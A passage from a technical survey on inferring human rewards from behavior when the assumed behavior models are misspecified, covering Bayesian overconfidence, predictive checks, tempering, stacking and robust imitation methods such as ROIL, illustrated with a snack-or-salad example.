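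Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, used this measure to design an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between three options that paid out at different unknown rates. The researchers wanted to know which of three models best described each person: repeating whatever just paid off, usually picking the option that looks best but with a tendency to stick with or switch from the previous choice, or alternating between exploring and exploiting. They trained a neural network on simulated choices to estimate the mutual information for different payout rates, then searched for the most informative rates. The resulting experiment identified people's models more efficiently than one with randomly drawn rates, as in earlier studies.

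A badly chosen task can fail to distinguish the candidate models. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who plan one, two or three steps ahead. They clicked to uncover rewards in a branching tree, with a penalty for each click, and then chose a path through it. In trees with two levels, all three kinds of planner behaved alike, and the observer identified the right one 33% of the time, no better than guessing. With six levels, this rose to 72%. Deeper trees also required more clicks, so shallower ones often gave more information per click. The observer knew the rewards throughout, so these results concern only inference about the behavior model.

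Scoring a question takes a lot of computation because the observer has to simulate the answers under every explanation and redo the inference for each one. Dubey and colleagues trained a network to predict the scores, and it picked the same best tree as the full calculation. In their small set of tasks, though, choosing the largest tree worked equally well when they inferred planning depth and memory together.

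Other researchers choose questions to learn about the reward function directly. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the situations in which a person should demonstrate a task and ask for whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends collecting another kind of feedback when it is unclear how the existing data relate to the reward, because the true reward function then has to fit both.

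*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that tries to control which biases affect a person's answers. The robot shows the person two ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer. For each question, it uses a separate β for every feature of the task, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and sets β to 0 for features it expects the person to overlook. It then picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the rewards. But the robot fixes these settings before it asks, so if it expects someone to overlook the distance from an obstacle and they notice it, the robot will attribute their answer to the wrong feature.

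## When the true model is not on the list

Candidate models can tie even when one of them is true, but there is a different problem when none of them is. Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with each other, so it divides 100% of the probability among them however badly they all describe the person.

### The closest candidate wins

Suppose the person in the snack example prefers the snack (d = +1) but always eats with a health-conscious friend, so they choose as if the snack were worth 2 less. The chance of a snack is then σ(1 − 2) = 0.269, and the person eats three snacks in ten meals. Neither model A nor model B includes the friend's influence.

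An observer who gives A and B equal weight ends up 98.2% sure that this person prefers the salad. Reweighting the models can't fix this, because A alone gives 98.2% and B alone gives more than 99.9%. Checking the fit doesn't help either, since model A with d = −1 puts the chance of a snack at exactly 0.269.

The usual measure of how far a candidate's predictions are from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

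D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the true probability of action a, q(a) is its probability under the candidate model, and the sum runs over the available actions. D is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the candidate assigns less probability to what the person does.

| Candidate | P(snack) | D from the true 0.269 | Posterior after ten meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
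| A, d = −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 96.5% |
| A, d = +1 | 0.731 | 0.46 | 1.8% |
| B, d = −1 | 0.731 | 0.46 | 1.8% |
| B, d = +1 | 0.953 | 1.66 | under 0.1% |

On average, each meal adds the difference in D to the logarithm of the odds between two candidates, so small differences accumulate. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually stays within a limited set of candidates, but this set can have several members and the posterior may never settle on one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart) proved for very flexible models that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest D. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that a prior that gives the closest candidate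 some weight is not enough to guarantee such results.

D measures predictions, and the candidate that predicts best can have the wrong reward function. The reassuring results in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* apply only when a reward function close to the true one explains the behavior. If only the assumed noise level is off, the paper's bound on the demonstrator's lost reward grows with the square of the error. The results don't cover the tempted person or the person eating with a friend. In the friend example, the reward difference that explains the meals is −1, but the true difference is +1.

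Some evidence suggests that more accurate candidate models usually improve reward inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that a tiny error in the behavior model can ruin the inferred reward, but only in an adversarial construction unlikely in practice. Under extra assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In experiments with several biases and environments, the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to real behavior.

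### Near-certainty between equally wrong models

When two candidates are equally far from the truth, the posterior usually doesn't stay near 50% for each, as Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They were trying to explain why biologists so often get probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees that contradict each other.

Their simplest example is a fair coin with only two candidate models, one in which it lands heads 40% of the time and one in which it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the second candidate by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so a modest excess of heads or tails makes one candidate nearly certain. After 1,000 tosses, both candidates keep a probability above 1% in only 27% of runs. After a million tosses, this falls to 0.9%.

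If one candidate is closer to the truth, its probability eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a long time. With candidates of 42% and 60%, after 1,000 tosses the worse one has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu say the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable".

The same thing happens in the snack example if the friend turns up at random for half the meals. The overall chance of a snack is then 0.5, halfway between model A's two predictions, 0.269 and 0.731. After 100 meals, an observer who uses only model A has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of the person's preference, and half of those confident conclusions are wrong.

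*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this problem in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience. One model received almost all the probability, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose drawing many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, computing the posterior for each, and averaging the results. For 53 snacks in 100 meals, model A's ordinary posterior gives a 99.8% probability that the person prefers the snack. The averaged posterior gives about 72%, because many of the redrawn datasets contain more salads than snacks. Averaging therefore reveals conclusions that depend on a few chance observations. It helps little with the person who always eats with the friend, because nearly every dataset redrawn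 from 30 snacks in 100 meals still contains more salads than snacks.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans discuss misspecification in an essay on using IRL to learn human values. An observer can misjudge what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, if someone keeps forgetting their password, IRL might infer that they intend to keep resetting it.

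In one of their examples, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The observer knows how unpleasant the work is and infers how much the person values finishing. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, then after six days of waiting they are very confident that the person doesn't value finishing enough to justify the work. When the person does the task after all, the estimate jumps back almost to where it started, because under that assumption the whole sequence can only be explained by a lot of noise. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

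Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true explanation can predict better, but only if the observer gets its details right.

To see how this affects a posterior, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the false explanation gives a probability of 0.99 to each day of work and 0.01 to what happens on day 100. The true explanation covers all 100 days but gives each day's action a probability of only 0.9, because the observer has underestimated the person's diligence. The probability of the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037, under the false explanation and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, under the true one. The data favor the false explanation by about 140 to 1.

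One objection is that a correct account of someone's goals should better predict the fine details of their behavior, such as which parts of a subject they study. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but cite a discouraging precedent. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

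The mistake about the boring task would show up if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the false explanation predicts that the person would ignore it. Some other mistakes would not show up even in this kind of test. Steinhardt and Evans describe another smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but a system meant to help him still shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

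Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. The two may still be linked, because people's choices may reflect their values better after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. An observer could try to predict only those choices, though they say turning this idea into a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

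### Checking whether any candidate fits

A posterior predictive check tests the whole list at once. The observer draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates new data with that candidate, and repeats this many times. If the real data look unusual among the simulations, something is wrong with the candidates or the prior.

The person who always eats with the friend passes this check, because the simulations average about 2.9 snacks in ten meals and the real number is three. But suppose the friend goes on holiday and the person eats seven snacks in ten meals. Under model A with d = −1, seven or more snacks would happen only 0.5% of the time. The check now fails, so the observer has reason not to trust the earlier conclusion, although the failure doesn't identify the cause.

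If the observer pooled all 20 meals, the ten snacks and ten salads would still give a 67% probability that the person prefers the salad. The observer learns more by comparing the two sets of meals, so the result depends on which features of the data they choose to check. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives an example from an analysis of horseflies. The model's parameter estimates passed a calibration test, but the simulated family trees differed slightly from the inferred ones in the relative lengths of their outer and inner branches. This difference exposed a wrong assumption about the shape of the tree.

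The observer may not know when the friend was there. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Benac, Hüyük and colleagues study records that leave out things the decision-maker could see, which can make the rewards from standard IRL misleading. Their algorithm estimates how much information may be missing. They tested it on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records.

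### Adding a model of random behavior

Another defense is to put a catch-all model on the list. The simplest one gives every action the same probability whatever the person wants, so under that model the person's choices leave the probability of each reward function at its prior value. If A, B and a random model start with equal weights, the random model has 46% of the weight after three snacks in ten meals, and the probability of "prefers the salad" is 76%, compared with 98.2% without the random model.

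This caution fades as the data accumulate. After 30 snacks in 100 meals, the random model has less than 0.1% of the weight, and the observer is again almost certain of the wrong answer. A random model protects the observer only if it predicts the behavior better than the other candidates. With 50 snacks in 100 meals, for example, it gets nearly all the weight, and the observer learns nothing about the person's preference.

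Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a graded version of this idea for a robot arm that moves cups around a kitchen. A person demonstrates a path by guiding the arm, and the robot infers what matters to the person from

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(path))

Φ(path) lists the features of the path that the robot can represent. In these experiments, the features were speed, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. θ gives the weight of each feature, and θ·Φ is the total cost of the path. β plays the same role as in the noisily rational model.

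The robot computes a joint posterior over θ and β. If some θ explains the demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on that θ and a high β. If none does, every θ fits best at a low β, where the demonstration is modeled as nearly random, so the posterior spreads over all θ at low β. When the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can ask the person for clarification or ignore the demonstration. For this to work, θ must have a fixed length, because doubling θ and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

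Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate how to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. They used 19 possible values of θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the sum over all possible paths with 1,500 sampled paths.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations, and the right θ from all 12 together |
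| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear θ, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β from some demonstrations, and a low β from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear θ from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

In the third task, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. The same failure occurs in the snack example. If an observer uses model A with an unknown β, three snacks in ten meals fit d = −1 with a β of about 0.85, which is too high for the behavior to look random.

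The fourth task was hard for a different reason. The robot added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push the arm to correct it while it moves. The full joint inference is too slow for this, so the robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A much larger push than necessary suggests the person cares about something else. In recordings from 12 more people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

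They then tested this in real time with 12 participants, who corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Bobu and colleagues compared a robot that estimated β, and learned less from a push the less likely its model was to explain it, with one that used a fixed β and learned fully from every push. Estimating β led to significantly smaller errors when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the feature was included (p = 0.9991).

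Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they didn't think the robot completed the task or understood their wishes any better. This makes sense, because ignoring a push to correct the cup's angle doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

A low β also doesn't identify what is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean the reward function lacks a feature or that people don't choose in a noisily rational way. Their demonstration tests used only three features, and they expect misspecification to be harder to detect with more flexible reward functions, because some θ will then explain almost any single demonstration. Detecting it would take many varied demonstrations that no single θ could explain together.

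### Tempering and stacking

An observer who expects every candidate to be wrong can learn more slowly from the data. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(R, M | data) ∝ P(data | R, M)^η × P(R, M)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and at η = 0 the observer never learns anything. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show why a value in between can help. They fitted curves to data in which the true relationship was a flat line. About half of the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the line, but every candidate assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was on the list, had substantial prior weight and was the candidate closest to the truth, yet the posterior moved toward increasingly complicated curves as the data grew.

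This happened because a mixture of bad curves can predict the data better than the best single curve. The mixture's predictions had a narrow spread near the noiseless points and a wider spread elsewhere, a pattern no single candidate could produce. Bayes' theorem favors such a mixture even though each curve in it is wrong. This matters for reward inference because each candidate has its own reward function, and the mixture can predict behavior well even when all of those reward functions are wrong.

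With a small enough η, the posterior concentrates on the closest candidate again, though it needs more data. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each value of η, the algorithm predicts every data point from the earlier ones and adds up the average error of the individual candidates, rather than the error of their mixture. It then picks the η with the smallest total. In one experiment with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did about as well as ordinary inference.

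In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) loosely compare SafeBayes to a predictive check, because it chooses a small η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. SafeBayes would detect no problem in the snack example, because the posterior quickly concentrates on model A with d = −1. Setting η to 0.5 by hand would lower the probability of "prefers the salad" from 98.2% to 89% after ten meals, but the probability would still be above 99.9% after 100 meals. At best, tempering makes the posterior concentrate on the closest candidate, which here has the wrong reward.

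Stacking gives up on finding one true model and looks for the combination that predicts best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights w that maximize

Σᵢ log Σ_M w_M P(aᵢ | all data except aᵢ, M)

The weights are at least zero and add up to one. Each model predicts every observation aᵢ using only the other observations, so it gets no credit for matching a data point that was used to fit it.

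In their simplest example, the data follow a bell curve centered on 3.4, and the eight candidates are bell curves of the same width centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data grow, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the curve centered on 3. Stacking keeps a combination of curves and predicts new data better, except in very small samples. Adding copies of the curve centered on 4 gives that curve more weight in Bayesian averaging and makes the predictions worse, but it doesn't change the stacked predictions. That stability would make stacking useful for a list that contains several versions of one bias.

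If stacking still spreads its weight over several models when there is plenty of data, probably none of them is right on its own. But a model's weight measures how useful it is for prediction, not the probability that its reward function is correct. Suppose the friend joins half the meals and the person, who still prefers the snack, takes it at 47 of 100 meals. Models A and B both infer d = −1, which means the person prefers the salad, but A puts the chance of a snack at 0.27 and B puts it at 0.73. Stacking gives A about 57% of the weight and B about 43%, which reproduces the observed 47% almost exactly, even though both models are wrong about what the person prefers.

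## Preparing for the worst demonstrator consistent with the data

Bayesian averaging, tempering and stacking all start from a list of behavior models, and the first two also need a prior. Sometimes an observer can't defend any prior. In the snack example, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior weights of models A and B, and the ten meals provide almost no evidence for choosing those weights. The observer can instead consider every policy that fits the data, whatever produced it, and prepare for the worst of them.

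The general theory is distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Its central object is the ambiguity set, a set of possible behaviors or data distributions that the observer treats as live without attaching probabilities to them. The observer then picks the decision x that solves

min over x of max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

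where Z is the unknown quantity and P is one possible distribution for it. Herbert Scarf introduced the approach in 1958 for a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. An ambiguity set defined by averages of this kind always contains some implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share the same averages. Later researchers therefore also built sets from all the distributions close to the observed data, such as Wasserstein balls.

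### A game between a learner and an adversary

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to demonstrations by setting up a zero-sum game. A learner chooses a policy π̂ that should imitate the demonstrator. An adversary chooses the policy π̌ that the demonstrator supposedly follows. The learner tries to minimize a loss L, which measures how much the two policies differ, and the adversary tries to maximize it:

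min over π̂ of max over π̌ of L(π̂, π̌), where μ(π̌) = μ̃

The condition on the right ties the adversary to the data. A feature is a number that describes a state and action, such as a car's speed or whether a meal is a snack. For any policy π,

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

is the expected discounted total of the features φ, and μ̃ is the same total in the demonstrations. The adversary may choose any policy that reproduces μ̃, while the learner may choose any policy at all.

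For example, suppose the ten meals in the snack example were five lunches and five dinners, but the observer recorded only the total of seven snacks. The adversary can choose any chances of a snack at lunch and at dinner that average 70%. The two extremes are a snack at every lunch and 40% of dinners, or at every dinner and 40% of lunches.

Under logarithmic loss, the learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice. A learner who predicts a snack with probability 90% at lunch and 50% at dinner has an average loss of 0.51 per meal if those probabilities are right. If the person actually snacks at 40% of lunches and every dinner, the average loss is 1.06. A learner who predicts 70% for both has an average loss of 0.61 for any demonstrator who snacks at 70% of meals overall, and no other prediction has a worst case this low.

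### Why the logarithmic loss leads to maximum entropy

Among all the policies that fit the total of seven snacks, 70% at both meals is also the most random, as measured by the entropy −Σ p log p. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof that this always happens when the ambiguity set fixes the averages of some features t(x). Under mild conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy has the form

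p*(x) = exp(α₀ + α·t(x))

The logarithm of p* is linear in the features, so the expected loss of p* depends only on the features' averages. Because those averages are the same throughout the ambiguity set, the adversary can't increase this loss by switching to another distribution. Any other prediction has a higher loss when the truth is p* itself, so its worst case is also higher.

Bashiri and colleagues apply the argument to whole trajectories. When each player chooses a probability distribution over trajectories and the loss is logarithmic, the learner's best strategy is

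P(trajectory) = exp(w·φ(trajectory)) / Z(w)

Here φ(trajectory) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, w holds one weight per feature, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is maximum entropy IRL, one of the most widely used IRL methods, so the game includes it as a special case.

For one choice between a snack and a salad, the formula is the noisily rational model with w in place of βd. An observer can arrive at it without believing that people are noisily rational, because it is the safest prediction given the averages. But the argument only supports using the formula for prediction. If a person chooses the snack seven times in ten, w = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An observer who reads this as a reward will conclude that the person prefers the snack, which is the same mistake as before if the person prefers salad but is tempted by the snack.

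Grünwald and Dawid don't recommend the approach. They warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximizing entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

### Other losses give other answers

The learner can also choose a loss that reflects which errors matter. If the loss is the chance that the learner and the demonstrator choose different foods at the same meal, the learner minimizes its worst-case loss by always eating a snack. It then disagrees with the demonstrator at 30% of meals, whatever the adversary does. Choosing a snack with 70% probability at both meals would lead to disagreement at 42% of them.

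For each loss in a broad class, Bashiri and colleagues show that the adversary's best policy maximizes a generalized form of entropy. Roughly, it is the policy hardest to imitate even for a learner who knows it. They suggest that either player's policy can serve as the final result, but only the adversary's policy has to match the observed features. In this example, the learner ends up with ten snacks in ten meals, although the demonstrator had seven.

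### From policies to occupancy measures

Solving the game directly is hard because there are so many policies. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) treats each player's strategy as a mixture of deterministic policies. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and 100 steps, there are 4^10,000 such policies. The paper uses the double oracle method, which starts with a few policies and repeatedly adds each player's best reply to the other. It often stops early, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many rounds.

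Bashiri and colleagues avoid this by describing each player through an occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Any nonnegative ρ corresponds to a real policy if it satisfies

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

for every state s′. The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts trajectories that start there, with probability p₀(s′), plus arrivals from other states and actions. To get the policy back, the observer divides ρ(s, a) by the total for state s.

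Let u be the learner's occupancy measure and v the adversary's. If the loss adds up over pairs of states and actions, the game becomes

min over w of max over v of min over u of [uᵀLv + w·(Φv − μ̃)]

L is now a table with the loss for each pair, and Φv is the adversary's feature total. The weights w penalize the adversary for departing from the observed total. With one player's strategy and the weights fixed, the objective is linear in the other player's numbers, so the problem is convex. On the same grid, each player has only 400 numbers to choose, or 40,000 if the policy may change at every step. The logarithmic loss isn't additive in this sense, so maximum entropy IRL still requires a separate algorithm.

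In practice, Bashiri and colleagues also penalize large values of w, which lets the adversary miss the observed averages slightly. This is reasonable because a finite sample only estimates those averages. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts v to increase the loss, moves it to the nearest valid occupancy measure, and finds the learner's best reply by linear programming. Unlike most IRL methods, it does not have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem inside the loop.

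On simulated grids, the new algorithm reached nearly the same losses as double oracle but ran much faster, taking 1.6 seconds instead of 30 on the smallest grid and 881 seconds instead of 4,970 on the largest. In a second experiment, which compared loss functions, penalizing the learner by its distance from the demonstrator led to fewer wrong predictions than counting mismatches or using random penalties, presumably because distance is what matters when moving around a grid.

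The third experiment used a simulated three-lane highway where the learner could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. Bashiri and colleagues compared their robust method with three older methods on the original highway and four new highways. Two of the older methods got worse as they saw more demonstrations, because they assumed near-optimal driving and the drivers' errors increasingly contradicted that assumption. The robust method performed very well throughout, even with a randomly drawn loss.

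But this result provides little evidence about systematic errors. The demonstrations came from a maximum entropy policy, so the drivers were noisily rational. The test also used the optimal policy for the reward function given by the weights w, rather than the learner's robust policy. In the snack example, this procedure gives a snack at every meal.

### Minimizing regret against every consistent demonstrator

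Matching averages requires the demonstrations to show each situation about as often as it comes up in practice. A teacher may instead concentrate on the hard parts or give disconnected examples. Suppose someone explains that they eat salad at home and a snack at parties, and gives one example of each. Half of the examples are snacks, but if the person eats 90% of their meals at home, snacks make up only 10% of their actual meals. A learner could match the 50% by serving snacks at all the parties and at 44% of the meals at home.

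Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, use the demonstrations only as evidence of what the person does in each situation, and ignore how often each situation appears. Their ambiguity set Π(D) contains every policy that agrees with the observed actions and does anything at all in states that the data D don't cover. ROIL, short for robust offline imitation learning, solves

min over π in Π(D) of max over π_e in Π(D) and w of [w·μ(π_e) − w·μ(π)]

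This is the regret relative to the demonstrator π_e, for the worst candidate demonstrator and the worst reward function of the form w·φ, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one.

The problem looks difficult because the adversary chooses both w and π_e. For a fixed learner, though, the worst regret is a convex function of w, so it is largest at a corner of the allowed region. Each corner puts all the weight on one feature, either as good or as bad, which gives 2k corners for k features. The algorithm has three steps:

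1. For each corner w, find b(w), the highest return that any policy in Π(D) can earn under that reward function. This is an ordinary planning problem.
2. Write the learner's policy as an occupancy measure u that agrees with the observed actions.
3. Minimize a number t such that t ≥ b(w) − w·Φu at every corner. This is a linear program, and t is the worst regret.

With five features, the method takes ten planning runs and one linear program with 401 unknowns on the 10 by 10 grid, while the joint inference over five behavior models took 50,000 planning runs. The limit on the weights makes this smaller computation possible, since several other natural limits would make the problem NP-hard.

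Geometrically, each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and its coordinates are its feature totals. The candidate demonstrators fill a region of this space. ROIL picks the Chebyshev center of that region, the point whose largest distance to any point in the region is as small as possible. With two features, the learner's policy is at the center of the smallest square that encloses the region.

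With one feature, such as the number of snacks a person eats per day, the region is an interval. If the person eats salad at every observed lunch and the observer has never seen a dinner, the demonstrators consistent with the data average between zero and one snack a day. ROIL serves a snack at half of the dinners, so its daily average is within 0.5 snacks of the person's true average.

### What ROIL guarantees

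If the demonstrations cover every state and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, only one policy is consistent with them, and ROIL recovers it exactly. Doko and colleagues prove that two well-known methods, LPAL and GAIL, can fail even then. Both are designed to reproduce how often each state appears in the data. LPAL chooses the policy whose feature totals are closest to those in the data. GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), trains the learner until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's.

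The guarantee disappears if even one state is missing from the data. In one of Doko and colleagues' examples, the first action leads either to a state worth 1 at every later step or to a state worth −1. The demonstrator always goes to the good state, but the data begin only after they arrive. ROIL has no evidence about the first action, so it chooses each action with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator earns 9 and ROIL earns 0. A method that matched state frequencies would infer the first action from the fact that the demonstrator is always in the good state.

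An observer who trusts the frequencies can add them back by allowing only policies whose feature totals are within ε of the observed ones. The regret relative to the demonstrator is then at most ε plus the largest error in the observed totals, which is essentially LPAL's guarantee.

Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40 by 40 grid and in a driving simulator, with up to 10,000 observed actions. When the data followed the demonstrator's own path, LPAL did very well. When a random walk chose the states and the demonstrator supplied only the actions, LPAL and GAIL did poorly however much data they had, while ROIL still worked. With little data, ROIL was overly cautious. A version of ROIL did much better by discarding reward functions under which the demonstrator did badly, but it relies on a limit to how suboptimal the demonstrator can be. The grid tests used optimal demonstrators, so they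 didn't show what happens when a person makes mistakes.

### What copying the demonstrator protects against

The ambiguity sets in both methods contain policies, and each policy could come from many combinations of wants and biases. This makes it possible to guarantee something without a behavior model. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that if the reward function is w·φ, then

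expected total reward of π = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward for every w. If the totals differ by at most ε and the weights are no larger than in ROIL, the rewards also differ by at most ε. The learner does about as well as the demonstrator even if the demonstrator is tempted, shortsighted or misinformed and the inferred reward function is wrong.

It also does about as badly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says that imitation isn't generally meant to outperform the demonstrator. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that methods which ignore the demonstrator's failings reproduce them. The snack example shows how much this can cost:

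| Share of snacks | Methods that lead to it | Loss per meal if the snack is better | Loss per meal if the salad is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Maximizing the reward inferred under model A, or minimizing mismatches in the game | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | Matching features, or playing the game with the logarithmic loss | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0% | Maximizing the reward inferred under model B | 1 | 0 |

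The basic version of ROIL can't handle this person, because no policy always takes both the snack and the salad. Doko and colleagues suggest an extension that keeps the learner close to the observed proportions, and this also gives about 70%.

Imitation avoids the loss of 1 that comes from trusting the wrong model, but it never reaches the loss of 0 that comes from trusting the right one. If the person prefers salad but gives in to temptation, the learner keeps serving snacks at 70% of meals and incurs the same loss as the person. More data would make the imitation more accurate but wouldn't reduce this loss. The learner that minimizes mismatches does even worse than the person, because it isn't required to match the person's features.

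The protection also applies only in the setting where the person was observed. If the snacks move to another room and no longer tempt the person, model B's formula without temptation predicts that someone who prefers salad would take a snack at about 27% of meals. A learner copying the old behavior would serve snacks at 70% of meals and do much worse than the person would alone. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) addresses a different kind of change by letting the adversary alter the transition function within limits. This prepares a robot for a more slippery floor, but the robot still aims to imitate the demonstrator's policy.

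The guarantee also weakens when the features leave out something important. Suppose a person has a snack at 40% of lunches and at every dinner, and a snack is worth 1 more than salad at dinner and 1 less at lunch. Compared with eating only salad, the person gains 0.3 per meal. A learner that matches only the overall share, serving snacks at 70% of both meals, gains nothing. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. Adding features reduces this problem but also makes the learner's behavior more like the demonstrator's.

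### When a learner can do better than the demonstrator

A learner can improve on the demonstrator if it knows something about the reward function that doesn't come from the demonstrator's behavior. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much weight it has. Their algorithm looks for the policy that beats the demonstrator by as much as possible under the least favorable weights.

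Suppose a snack scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, while a salad scores 0 and 1. A person who eats seven snacks and three salads averages 0.7 for taste and 0.3 for health. If the kitchen also has fruit that scores 0.8 on both, serving fruit is better than the person's choices however they weigh taste against health. If there are only snacks and salads, any change in the mix raises one score and lowers the other, so the safest choice is to copy the person.

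Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, where it was told that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. A learner that matched the demonstrator's features had the same collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. The feature-matching learner copied this behavior, but Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without any collisions. It drove the same way when given no demonstrations, so all of the improvement here came from the information about which features were good or bad.

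If the learner doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its opposite. Doing this for every feature removes any guaranteed improvement and makes the algorithm imitate the demonstrator. The observer in the original snack example likewise doesn't know whether a snack is better or worse than a salad.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for improving on demonstrations from people who settle for an acceptable result. It trains a policy to do better than individual demonstrations on every feature, by a margin. In a simulated moon landing, non-expert human players averaged 173 points, and five older methods scored between −569 and −75. One version of the new method averaged 193, but the other four scored between −487 and 6, so the improvement depended heavily on training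 details. The method also requires knowing whether higher or lower values of each feature are better, which is fairly obvious for a spacecraft's speed and tilt.

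## Ambiguity sets built from noise and suboptimality bounds

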